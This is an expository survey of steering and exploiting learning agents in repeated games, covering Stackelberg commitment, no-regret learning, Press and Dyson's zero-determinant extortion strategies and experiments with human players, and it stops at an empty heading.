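# Steering and Exploiting Learning Agents in Repeated Games

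## Repeated games, learners and three meanings of "exploit"

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round and collect a payoff each time. Two shops that set their prices every morning are playing one, and so are two advertisers who bid against each other in a daily auction. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have long used repeated games to study how cooperation arises among players who care only about their own payoffs. Another line of research studies games between a learner and a controller. The learner changes its behavior in response to past payoffs. The controller knows this and chooses its own moves (or the payments it offers) to influence what the learner does later.

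How much the controller gains from this depends on the game, on how the learner learns, and, to a surprising degree, on what "exploit" means.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The stage game is the single round that the players repeat. The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows the payoffs that *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* lists as the most common in the literature, with the row player's payoff first.

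| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a choice that earns a player the most against a given choice by the other player. Here defection is the best response whatever the other player does, since it earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The prisoner's dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

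A player's security level is the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. Each strategy, including random mixtures, has a worst-case average payoff, and the security level is the highest of these. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector never gets less than 1, and no other strategy guarantees as much, so the security level is 1.

Repeating a game leaves the payoffs of each round unchanged but adds many strategies, because a player can now react to what happened before. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against such a player, constant defection earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while constant cooperation earns 3 in every round. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the two often cooperated. Theory allows for this, but as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) summarize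 the folk theorem in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, a long enough game has equilibria that support nearly any individually rational payoff, which means roughly any payoff above the security level. Equilibrium analysis alone therefore cannot predict where two players will end up, so one also has to look at how they learn.

### What commitment is worth

The value of influencing another player already shows up in a single round, if one player can bind itself in advance. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses this game:

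| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down in either column. The column player can see this, so it plays Left, and the row player gets 1. (Up, Left) is the only Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose the row player can commit to Down and the column player sees the commitment. The column player's best response is Right, so the row player earns 2 and gains by giving up its better action. Conitzer points out that merely announcing Down would not work, because once the column player had settled on Right, the row player would want to switch to Up and earn 3. The column player would foresee the switch and play Left.

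The row player does better still by committing to a random mix. If it commits to playing Up 49% of the time and Down 51%, the column player gets an average of 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left. The column player therefore chooses Right, and the row player averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. This average approaches 2.5 as the mix approaches half and half. At exactly half and half, the column player is indifferent, so the row player averages 2.5 if the column player chooses Right but only 0.5 if it chooses Left.

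The 2.5 is the row player's Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to one fixed, possibly random, strategy to which the other player best-responds. (It is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied firms that move first.) This value is never lower than what the player earns in a Nash equilibrium. The usual definition assumes that ties are broken in favor of the player who commits, but *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cautions that this convention doesn't predict how any particular learning algorithm behaves at a tie. A careful controller therefore adjusts its probabilities slightly to avoid the tie and accepts 2.49.

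In a repeated game, the controller does not have to announce its commitment, because the learner can infer it from play. *Intelligent Players in a Fictitious Play Framework* (Vundurthy, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2021) works through an example in which the learner uses fictitious play, meaning it best-responds to the observed frequencies of the controller's past moves. The controller gets 6 at the Nash equilibrium and 7 if it plays action D in every round. If it instead repeats a cycle of one round of its other action, U, and five of D, the learner settles on the reply the controller wants, and the controller averages 14.17 (again assuming a tie is broken in its favor). The learner's average falls from 10 at the equilibrium to 7.83.

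### How a learner keeps score

Fictitious play is one learning rule among many, and not a very safe one. To compare rules, theorists mostly use external regret: the gap between the payoff of the best single action in hindsight and the payoff the learner received, with the other player's moves held fixed. Written out for n rounds, the external regret per round is

(1/n) × [ max over actions a of Σ u(a, i) − Σ u(aᵢ, i) ],

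where u(a, i) is what action a would have paid in round i and aᵢ is the action the learner took. A no-regret learner is one whose external regret per round goes to zero against any opponent. (A stricter measure, swap regret, compares each action with a replacement on just the rounds where the learner used it.)

Multiplicative weights is the standard rule that achieves this. The learner gives every action a weight of 1. After each round it multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power of that action's payoff divided by h, where h is the largest possible payoff and ε is a learning rate. It then picks its next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. In an example from Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, ε is 1 and payoffs are 0 or 1, so an action's weight doubles whenever it pays:

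| Round | Action that pays 1 | Weights of A and B | Chance of picking it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | A | 2, 1 | 2/3 |
| 3 | B | 4, 1 | 1/5 |
| 4 | B | 4, 2 | 1/3 |

The learner's expected total payoff is 1/2 + 2/3 + 1/5 + 1/3 = 1.7. Playing either action in every round would have earned 2, so the external regret is 0.3, or 0.075 per round.

A smaller ε makes the learner steadier. Hartline shows that if ε is set to the square root of (ln k)/n, for k actions and n rounds, the regret per round is at most 2hε. For two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is less than 0.017. To use this rule, the learner must see the payoff of every action after every round. Hartline also gives a version for learners that see only the payoff of the action they took, but it requires some random exploration and converges more slowly.

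The randomness matters because a learner that always takes the action with the highest total so far is predictable. An opponent can make the action it will choose yield 0 and the other yield 1 in every round. The learner then gets nothing, while at least one of the two fixed actions would have yielded 1 in at least half the rounds.

### Two kinds of learner

The definition of external regret holds the other player's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that a learner has low regret only if it defects in almost every round, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any fixed sequence of moves.

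If a learner and a tit-for-tat player both cooperate for ten rounds, the learner earns 30. Defecting against those same ten cooperations would have earned 50, so the learner has an external regret of 20, or 2 per round, and the per-round regret stays at 2 however long they keep cooperating. But the learner could not have earned 50 by defecting throughout, because the tit-for-tat player would have started defecting in round two, and the learner would have earned 5 + 9 = 14.

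A learner that compares single actions in this way ends up defecting whatever the other player does, because defection earns at least 1 more than cooperation in every round. After n rounds, defection's total is ahead by at least n. Under multiplicative weights with ε = 0.1 and a top payoff of 5, the odds of cooperating are then at most 1.1 to the power −n/5, which is roughly 1 to 7 after 100 rounds and less than 1 to 10,000 after 500. Powers and Shoham, in *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, note that such a learner earns 1 per round against tit-for-tat, while constant cooperation would earn 3. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, add that when both players minimize external regret, their average play converges to mutual defection.

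Treating the other players' moves as fixed is a sensible approximation in a large crowd, where one player's moves hardly affect what the others do next. Powers and Shoham make the same point. The approximation works against the learner when the same few players keep meeting.

The alternative is to compare whole strategies by their long-run payoffs, including the effects of opponents' reactions. De Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* gave an early algorithm for this. The learner has a small set of strategies, say "always cooperate" and "always defect", and plays in phases. In phase i, it picks a strategy at random with probability 1/i and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. It follows the chosen strategy for several consecutive rounds, one more each time that strategy is picked, and counts only the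 payoffs it actually received.

This works because of the length of the phases. Against tit-for-tat, a learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, so a phase of L rounds averages 1 + 4/L. If it switches back, it earns 0 and then 3 per round, which averages 3 − 3/L. Defection therefore looks better in phases of up to three rounds, and cooperation looks better in longer ones. A learner that judges each round by itself never sees this difference, which is the failure Poland and Hutter, in *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, describe for standard algorithms in the same game. De Farias and Megiddo prove that their learner does at least as well against tit-for-tat as constant cooperation would, so in that sense a controller can teach it to cooperate.

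Wolfe and Plotkin study a smoother learner of the same type and derive the exact condition for teaching it to cooperate. In their version of the dilemma, a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains a larger amount b. The learner has one probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated and another for after the other player defected, and it nudges both in whichever direction raises its long-run payoff. Let r be the controller's reciprocity, defined as its probability of cooperating after a cooperation minus its probability of cooperating after a defection. For each extra unit of cooperation, the learner gives up c and gets back b × r, so it moves toward cooperation when r exceeds c/b and away from it when r falls short. If b is twice c, a controller that cooperates 90% of the time after cooperation and 30% after defection teaches the learner to cooperate. If the 30%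 rises to 50%, the controller teaches it to defect. A controller that always cooperates also teaches defection, because its r is 0.

Such learners can learn to cooperate, but they do not necessarily do so by themselves. When Wolfe and Plotkin simulated a population of them with identical learning rates, all of them ended up defecting unconditionally.

Theorists have since turned the strategy-by-strategy comparison into a measure called policy regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) defines it as the shortfall against the best fixed policy, given the responses that policy would have provoked. Policy regret can conflict with external regret. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora and colleagues (2018) show that in some settings, any sequence of play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other, but that the conflict disappears when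 the opponent uses a suitable regret-minimizing algorithm. Tit-for-tat is a simple example of the difference. Liu and colleagues show that when both players use it, their external regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but they have little regret when the measure accounts for each side's reactions.

Comparing whole strategies has its own weakness, because the learner has to try them out. De Farias and Megiddo's guarantee holds only against a "flexible" opponent, one whose behavior eventually stops depending on earlier history. A "grim" player, who cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, is not flexible. Powers and Shoham imagine a learner that doesn't know whether it faces a grim player or someone who always cooperates. It can find out only by defecting, and if the other player is grim, the chance of lasting cooperation is gone. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022),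 in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove a more general result. A learner that settles on one strategy for good may miss a better one. For any learner that never stops switching, they can construct a game and a partner who rewards only a more patient learner. This result covers de Farias and Megiddo's algorithm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that compares single actions does not respond to reward and punishment, so a controller cannot teach it to cooperate through its moves alone, or earn more than about 1 per round against it. A learner that responds to reciprocity can learn to cooperate, but it can learn to accept a bad deal in the same way.

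### What counts as exploiting a learner

Writers on this subject use "exploit" to mean at least three things: the controller outscores the learner, earns more than its own Stackelberg value, or pushes the learner below the learner's security level. Often only some of these happen, but all three do if a controller defects forever against someone who always cooperates. The controller then earns 5 and the cooperator 0, while the Stackelberg value and the security level are both 1.

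Outscoring the other player is the everyday meaning of "exploit", and it suits symmetric games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, call a strategy a "rival" if its user never ends up with less than the other player. Constant defection and extortion both qualify. Extortion holds the other player to a fixed, unequal share of the gains over mutual defection, and it gave computer players a score advantage over human subjects in the experiments reported in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*. However, a player can outscore its opponent and still do poorly. A constant defector finishes 5 points ahead of a tit-for-tat player but earns about 1 per round when 3 was available. A player can also come out ahead without harming the other. In Conitzer's game, the row player that commits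 to Down earns 2 to the column player's 1, but the column player gets exactly its Nash equilibrium payoff, and the row player still earns less than its Stackelberg value. Outside symmetric games, the comparison may be meaningless, because adding 10 to every payoff of the column player would put it ahead without changing anyone's incentives.

The Stackelberg comparison avoids that problem because it involves only the controller's own payoffs. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, construct a game in which the controller's Stackelberg value is 0 and the learner has a safe action that always gives it 0. The learner favors whichever action would have earned the most so far. The controller plays one action for the first half of the game, which leads the learner to choose a reply worth 0 to the controller. The controller then switches to its other action,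 the learner moves to the safe action, and the controller receives 2 per round until the end, averaging about 1 over the whole game. The learner finishes near 0, its security level, with almost no external regret, so it has not failed by its own standard.

However, a controller can beat the Stackelberg value without gaining at the learner's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma that value is 1, because the best response to any fixed mixture of moves is to defect. A tit-for-tat controller that teaches a learner to cooperate earns 3, and so does the learner. Tit-for-tat can beat the benchmark because it reacts to the learner's moves, and the benchmark covers only commitments to a fixed mixture of moves in the stage game.

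Pushing a learner below its security level is the clearest harm of the three, and it can happen without any profit to the controller. The predictable learner that always follows the best total so far could guarantee itself an average of 1/2 by tossing a coin, but an opponent who predicts its choices holds it to 0. If the opponent's own payoff is always 0, it has harmed the learner without outscoring it or beating any benchmark. No-regret learners are safe from this in the long run because they do about as well as the best fixed action, and some fixed action always earns at least the security level against the opponent's average play.

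None of the three tells us whether the learner would have been better off had the controller left it alone. For that one needs a baseline, and the natural one is what the learner would have earned had both sides simply played the Nash equilibrium. Powers and Shoham give a small game that shows the range:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is always better for the row player in the short run. The column player answers with Left, so the row player earns 2 and the column player earns 1. If the row player is a controller facing a learner, it can keep playing Up until the learner discovers Right. The controller then earns 3 and the learner earns 2, so both gain. This is steering, and it would be strange to call it exploitation, although the controller earns more than the learner. But the controller can earn still more by playing Up only a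 third of the time, which makes Right just barely worthwhile for the learner. The controller then earns about 3.67, its Stackelberg value, while the learner's payoff drops to 0.67, which is exactly its security level and less than the 1 it earned before any steering.

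## Forcing a payoff relation in the prisoner's dilemma

A tit-for-tat player, who copies the other player's last move, gets the same average payoff as the other player over a long game, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that tit-for-tat belongs to a large family of strategies that tie the two average payoffs together, often on unequal terms. For example, a controller can gain three points above the mutual-defection payoff for every point the learner gains above it. The learner's best response is then to cooperate in every round.

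William Press, a computer scientist, came across these strategies by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), the website Edge's discussion of the paper, he recalls searching for stable strategies with a program that kept crashing. The crashes all occurred on one plane in the space of strategies. Press had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, but on this plane it doesn't. He showed the problem to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who sent back the general result a day later.

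### Why one player is enough

Press and Dyson work with memory-one strategies, in which a player's move depends only on the previous round. Such a strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating: after both players cooperated (CC), after only the player cooperated (CD), after only the opponent cooperated (DC), and after both defected (DD). In their worked example, the controller's probabilities are 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0, in that order.

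Suppose the learner tosses a coin to choose its move in every round. Each outcome then leads to the next with fixed probabilities, and the share of rounds with each outcome approaches a constant. Out of every 48 rounds, an average of 7 are CC, 7 are CD, 17 are DC and 17 are DD, where the first letter is the controller's move. Under the usual payoffs, the controller averages 2.56 per round and the learner 1.52. The controller gains 1.56 over mutual defection, three times the learner's gain of 0.52.

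The same ratio would hold whatever the learner did. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that tracks the controller's probability of cooperating from one round to the next. If the controller has just cooperated, that probability counts as 1, so a probability of 11/13 for the next round is a change of −2/13, or −4/26. If the controller has just defected, it counts as 0, so the change equals the new probability.

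| Outcome | Controller's gain over 1 | Learner's gain over 1 | Controller's gain minus 3 × learner's | Change in the controller's chance of cooperating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CC | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4/26 |
| CD | −1 | 4 | −13 | −13/26 |
| DC | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the expected changes add up to the difference between the last probability and the first. That difference is never more than 1, so the average change per round goes to zero. In every row, the change is the fourth column divided by 26, so the fourth column must average zero too. The controller's average gain is therefore exactly three times the learner's. With the coin-tossing learner, the fourth column's sum over 48 rounds is 7 × (−4) + 7 × (−13) + 17 × 7 = 0.

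This argument does not depend on how the learner chooses its moves, so the relation holds even if the learner remembers the whole history or changes its strategy halfway through.

The general recipe is to pick three numbers α, β and γ and set

(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄) = α(3, 0, 5, 1) + β(3, 5, 0, 1) + γ(1, 1, 1, 1),

where p₁ to p₄ are the controller's probabilities of cooperating after CC, CD, DC and DD. If x is the controller's average payoff and y the learner's, this forces αx + βy + γ = 0. The only restriction is that p₁ to p₄ must lie between 0 and 1. Press and Dyson's own proof writes the long-run averages in terms of determinants of four-by-four matrices, in which the controller alone sets one column. The recipe makes that column identical to another, and a determinant with two identical columns is zero. They therefore named these strategies zero-determinant strategies.

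The restriction on probabilities rules out some payoff relations. For example, a controller cannot fix its own average payoff, because the only candidate strategy is to repeat its own last move forever.

### Why a learner gives in

Suppose both players have been defecting, so each earns 1 point per round, and the learner cooperates once. It loses 1 point in that round. The controller then starts cooperating with probability 7/26 and, once it has started, continues with probability 1/2 after each round, for an average of two rounds. Each of those rounds gives the learner, which has gone back to defecting, 5 points instead of 1. The learner's expected gain from them is 7/26 × 2 × 4, or about 2.15 points. Overall, the learner gains about 1.15 points on average, and the controller about 3.46.

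The two average payoffs lie on a rising line, so any change that helps the learner helps the controller three times as much. A learner that notices this has a reason to cooperate more. Both payoffs are highest when the learner always cooperates. The controller then cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds and averages 41/11, or about 3.73, while the learner averages 21/11, or about 1.91.

A learner that improves in small steps could in principle get stuck before it reaches its maximum payoff. Press and Dyson simulated ten versions of such a learner against an extortioner with a factor of 5, and all ten reached the maximum, where the extortioner gets 3.94 and the learner gets 1.59. They had no general proof. Chen and Zinger later supplied one for endless games, and *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended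 it to games in which later rounds count for less. In the extended proof, the learner may start from any memory-one strategy and make any change that raises its payoff. When no such change is left, it cooperates in every round.

In this way the extortioner outscores the learner and earns far more than its Stackelberg value of 1. It cannot push the learner below its security level of 1, because every point on the line gives the learner at least that much. As the extortion factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33), but the learner's approaches 1, so the learner's incentive to cooperate shrinks toward zero.

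### Equalizers and generous strategies

The same recipe gives strategies with different effects. An equalizer fixes the learner's average payoff at a level the controller chooses. For example, one equalizer cooperates with probability 2/3 after CC, 0 after CD, 2/3 after DC and 1/3 after DD. After each round, the controller's probability of cooperating changes by (2 − the learner's payoff)/3. Since these changes average zero, the learner averages 2 whatever it does. The controller can set any level from 1 to 3 this way.

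A learner that faces a fixed equalizer has nothing to learn, because all its strategies earn the same payoff. But the controller can raise that payoff when the learner behaves as the controller wants and lower it otherwise. Press and Dyson suggest that the controller could tie the learner's payoff to any property of the learner's last 1,000 moves, as long as it adjusts slowly enough to see how the learner responds. This would be a very general method of steering, but the controller gives up control of its own payoff. Against a constant defector, the equalizer in the example averages only 0.75, which is less than its security level.

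A generous strategy works like extortion, but it makes the controller's shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3 a fixed multiple of the learner's shortfall. For a multiple of 3, the controller can cooperate with probabilities 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11 after CC, CD, DC and DD. The controller never outscores the learner, but the learner still earns most by cooperating fully, which gives both players 3.

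The differences are easiest to see in Wolfe and Plotkin's version of the dilemma, where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. Their learner moves toward cooperation when the controller's reciprocity exceeds c/b. Reciprocity is the increase in the controller's probability of cooperating when the learner has just cooperated rather than defected. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund show that among strategies that respond only to the other player's last move, equalizers are those with a reciprocity of exactly c/b. An extortioner with factor χ never cooperates after a defection and cooperates with probability (b + χc)/(c + χb) after a cooperation. If b is twice c and the factor is 3, that probability is 5/7, which is above the threshold of 1/2. For larger factors it falls toward 1/2, so the extortioner rewards cooperation only slightly more than it has to and keeps the rest of the gain.

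### What extortion needs from the learner

In their paper's title, Press and Dyson claim dominance over "any evolutionary opponent". They use the term more narrowly than it sounds, to mean a player who adjusts its strategy to raise its own score and doesn't think about the controller's motives.

Extortion works only if the learner judges its strategies by their long-run payoff. A multiplicative-weights learner compares single actions instead, so it soon defects almost always. The extortioner then defects too and earns about 1. The learner avoids extortion only because its comparison leaves out the later reward for cooperating.

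The payoffs also matter. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2.6 instead of 1, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but a learner that started from constant defection would lose by occasionally cooperating. Press and Dyson's formula for the first step is negative whenever the players' combined payoff is lower when only one of them defects than when both do. Miyagawa and colleagues exclude such games from their proof.

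A learner that does see the reward may still refuse it. Press and Dyson compare this situation to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, every point the learner gives up by defecting lowers the controller's score by 3. A controller that notices this may lower its factor. But if it has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, resisting lowers the learner's own score without changing the controller's strategy.

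Chen and Fu, in *Outlearning extortioners* (2023), turn this refusal into a fixed policy. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner facing it earns the most by asking for a fair split. The generous strategy with multiple 3 is an example. When the learner uses this strategy, each player enforces a line, so their average payoffs lie where the two lines cross. The table shows the extortioner's payoff at that point alongside its payoff against a learner that cooperates fully.

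| Extortion factor | Payoff against full cooperation | Payoff against the generous strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 |

An extortioner that adjusts its factor to earn more will gradually lower it to 1 against the generous player. Until then, the generous player also earns less than it could. At factor 3 it earns 1.50, but it would earn 1.91 by giving in. The extortioner is now the learner, and the generous player controls it by refusing to change strategy.

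### What extortion needs from the extortioner

The extortioner must therefore keep its strategy fixed while the learner adapts. This is hard because once the learner cooperates fully, the extortioner earns 3.73 but could get 5 in the next round by defecting outright. If it also pursues short-term gains, it abandons the strategy that produced the cooperation.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund studied extortion between two populations that evolve against each other, hosts and the symbionts that live in them. When both evolved at a similar pace, neither side could extort the other. When the symbionts adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually extorted them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. Biologists call this a Red King effect, in which the side that evolves more slowly gets the larger share.

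Extortion does much worse within a single population, because successful extortioners multiply and meet each other, and two extortioners hold each other to the mutual-defection payoff of 1. Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak made this objection in the discussion on Edge. They added that Press and Dyson's opponents "don't evolve but adapt", since evolution requires a population.

Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, analyzed several such contests. In one, an equalizer that holds every opponent's average payoff to 2 meets Pavlov, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. The equalizer averages about 2.45 to Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match. But Pavlov players earn 3 against each other, compared with 2 for equalizers, and in the model Pavlov drives the equalizer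 to extinction from any starting mix. When Adami and Hintze let strategies mutate in a simulated population of 1,024 that began with this equalizer, the population evolved into generous cooperators.

Adami and Hintze found an exception in players who can recognize their own kind, cooperating with them and using the equalizer on everyone else. Such players would take over a population of constant defectors if they made up more than 20% of it at the start. The advantage would probably be short-lived, since other strategies could evolve to counteract the recognition. Extortion can also survive in very small populations, where beating a neighbor matters more than a high score. In the larger populations that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated, extortion was never the most common strategy, and it mainly helped populations escape from mutual defection. Extortioners do as well as defectors in a population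 of defectors, so they can spread there by chance, and Pavlov players can then displace them.

### People against extortionate programs

People learn from payoffs, but they also care about how others treat them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. They did not tell the students how long the game would last or that the opponent was a program. Each point of the usual payoffs was worth 10 euro cents, according to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyzes the data.

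The strongly extortionate program enforced the factor of 3 from the example above, but with slightly different probabilities (9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0). The strongly generous program used the generous strategy with a multiple of 3. The two mild programs used a factor of 1.5.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongly extortionate | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 14 | €0.208 |
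| Mildly generous | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 16 | €0.237 |

The payoff relations held well even in a game of only 60 rounds. Both extortionate programs scored higher than the students, and both generous programs scored lower. But the strongly extortionate program earned only roughly half of the €0.37 or so per round that it would have earned from a fully cooperative student. The students who faced it earned €17.65 on average, including a €10 show-up fee, while those who faced the strongly generous program earned €26.78.

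Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7% against the generous ones, although both gave similar financial incentives to cooperate. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation rose from 53.0% to 76.0% against the generous programs. The rise against the extortionate programs, from 30.3% to 39.7%, was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with 1 of the 30 facing a generous one.

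This refusal cost the students money, but it cost the program more. A student who cooperated 10% less against the strong extortioner lost about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. (The theoretical ratio is 3 to 1.) More than half of the participants said afterward that a concern for equality had influenced them. But deliberate punishment may not explain the whole gap in cooperation. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Since extortionate programs cooperate less, a habit of copying the program's last move would also have kept cooperation low.

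Another possible explanation is that 60 rounds were too few to discover what the program rewards. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* addresses both possibilities. 256 students played against the same two strong programs. Half of them knew that the opponent was a computer, and half played 500 rounds instead of 60.

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they were playing a computer and played 500 rounds. In that case it averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program averaged 2.26. Students cooperated with the two at similar rates, 68.4% and 64.5%. Against the extortionate program, their cooperation rose from 56.3% in the first 100 rounds to 75.7% in the last 100, and in the final 60 rounds the program averaged 3.13 points, more than mutual cooperation yields. When students knew they were playing a computer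 but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When they didn't know, the generous program earned more, by a larger margin over 500 rounds than over 60.

People behave somewhat like Press and Dyson's learner if they have enough time and know there is no person to resent. Those who lacked that knowledge did not do so within 500 rounds. Even in the most favorable condition, the extortioner's payoff stayed well below its theoretical maximum of 3.73.

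Other experiments gave people the controller's role. In D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo's *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021), people tried to extort their partners but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts only broke down cooperation. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* describes a game in which one player in each group could replace a partner, which made it riskier for the partner to resist extortion. Among the players with this power, the 13 who turned to extortion averaged 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while the 16 who did not averaged 22.1.

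A reward from outside the game can have a similar effect. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports an experiment in which extortionate players outscored their partners but earned less from the game than generous players did in groups without a bonus. A €10 bonus for coming out ahead still made extortion worthwhile. Partners often defected in protest, but this had little influence on players whose main reward was the bonus, and the extortioners did not become more cooperative as the game went on.

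### Games that end and games that change

Press and Dyson's result applies to a game that never ends. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, determine which relations between expected payoffs one player can enforce when the game continues after each round with a fixed probability. They prove that the controller does not need a long memory to enforce these relations. If any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that switches between two fixed mixtures of actions. The probability of using each mixture depends only on the learner's last move and the mixture the controller used in the last round.

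They also derive how long the game must last on average for a controller to enforce a relation. The controller does this by correcting in later rounds for what happened in earlier ones, which is impossible if the game ends too soon. For an extortion factor of 3 and the usual payoffs, their formula gives a minimum continuation probability of 9/13, or an average length of 3.25 rounds.

Equal payoffs are harder to enforce than unequal ones. To match the payoff of an opponent who always cooperates, a controller must never defect, because a single defection puts it ahead and it can't lose that lead. If the opponent always defects, the controller must do the same, or it falls behind and can't catch up. Its first move, made before it has seen the opponent play, can't satisfy both conditions. In an endless game a single round doesn't affect the average payoff, which is why tit-for-tat can guarantee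 equality there. Dimou and McAvoy show that no strategy can guarantee exact equality in a prisoner's dilemma with a finite expected length.

Approximate equality is still possible, and McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues (2025), in *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, show that a controller can learn to enforce it. They study stochastic games, in which the payoffs depend on a state that changes over time, partly in response to the players' moves. Their main theorem replaces the relation between long-run payoffs with a condition on pairs of consecutive rounds. In an ordinary repeated game, the controller's next move offsets, on average, the effect of the learner's last move on the balance between their payoffs. In a stochastic game, the controller may not be able to do this in the next round, so it also has to keep track of the corrections still due.

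McAvoy and colleagues call the controller in their simulations an enforcer. It uses neural networks to learn both its strategy and this account, and training reduces the amount by which each pair of rounds violates the condition. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, they trained the enforcer to equalize payoffs against 100 random opponents in succession, in games that averaged 100 rounds. It learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat without ever having encountered tit-for-tat.

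They also tried a game with two levels of cooperation. Mild cooperation costs a player 1 and gives the other 3, while full cooperation costs 2.5 and gives 4. Two mild cooperators therefore earn 2 each, and two full cooperators earn 1.5 each. An enforcer that aimed for equal payoffs made mutual mild cooperation the learner's best option, even though the efficient outcome had not been specified. When they set a generous relation that no strategy can enforce exactly in this game, the enforcer's strategy still made mutual mild cooperation the best outcome for a selfish learner.

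An exact or nearly exact linear relation between the two players' payoffs is also useful because it controls how they change throughout learning, not just where they end up. A learner facing Pavlov may also end up cooperating, but the controller's payoff can fall along the way. Against tit-for-tat, the two payoffs rise together, so it matters less if learning stops early.

A learner may not find its best response even when the incentive is well designed. In another test, each round of the prisoner's dilemma was followed by rounds with zero payoff, and the learner used policy gradient, a standard method that adjusts a strategy in small steps to raise its payoff. Over 100 runs, payoffs rose on average, but some learners made little progress. McAvoy and colleagues examined one of these failures and found that the enforcer had made cooperation the learner's best option, but the learner had not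 found it.

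## What a controller can earn against a no-regret learner

Extortion fails against multiplicative weights and most other standard no-regret algorithms because they compare single actions. A controller can instead influence such a learner through the past payoffs that the learner uses to pick its next action.

### What low regret protects

In the long run, a no-regret learner averages at least its security level s, the expected payoff it can guarantee with some random mix of actions. Against any sequence of the controller's moves, at least one action in that mix would average at least s. The learner's total external regret R after n rounds is how far its total payoff falls short of its best fixed action's, so it averages at least s − R/n per round, and R/n goes to zero as n grows.

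The argument uses the controller's actual moves, so it also applies when the controller reacts to the learner. Low regret protects the learner's payoff but doesn't directly limit the controller's.

### The controller's floor

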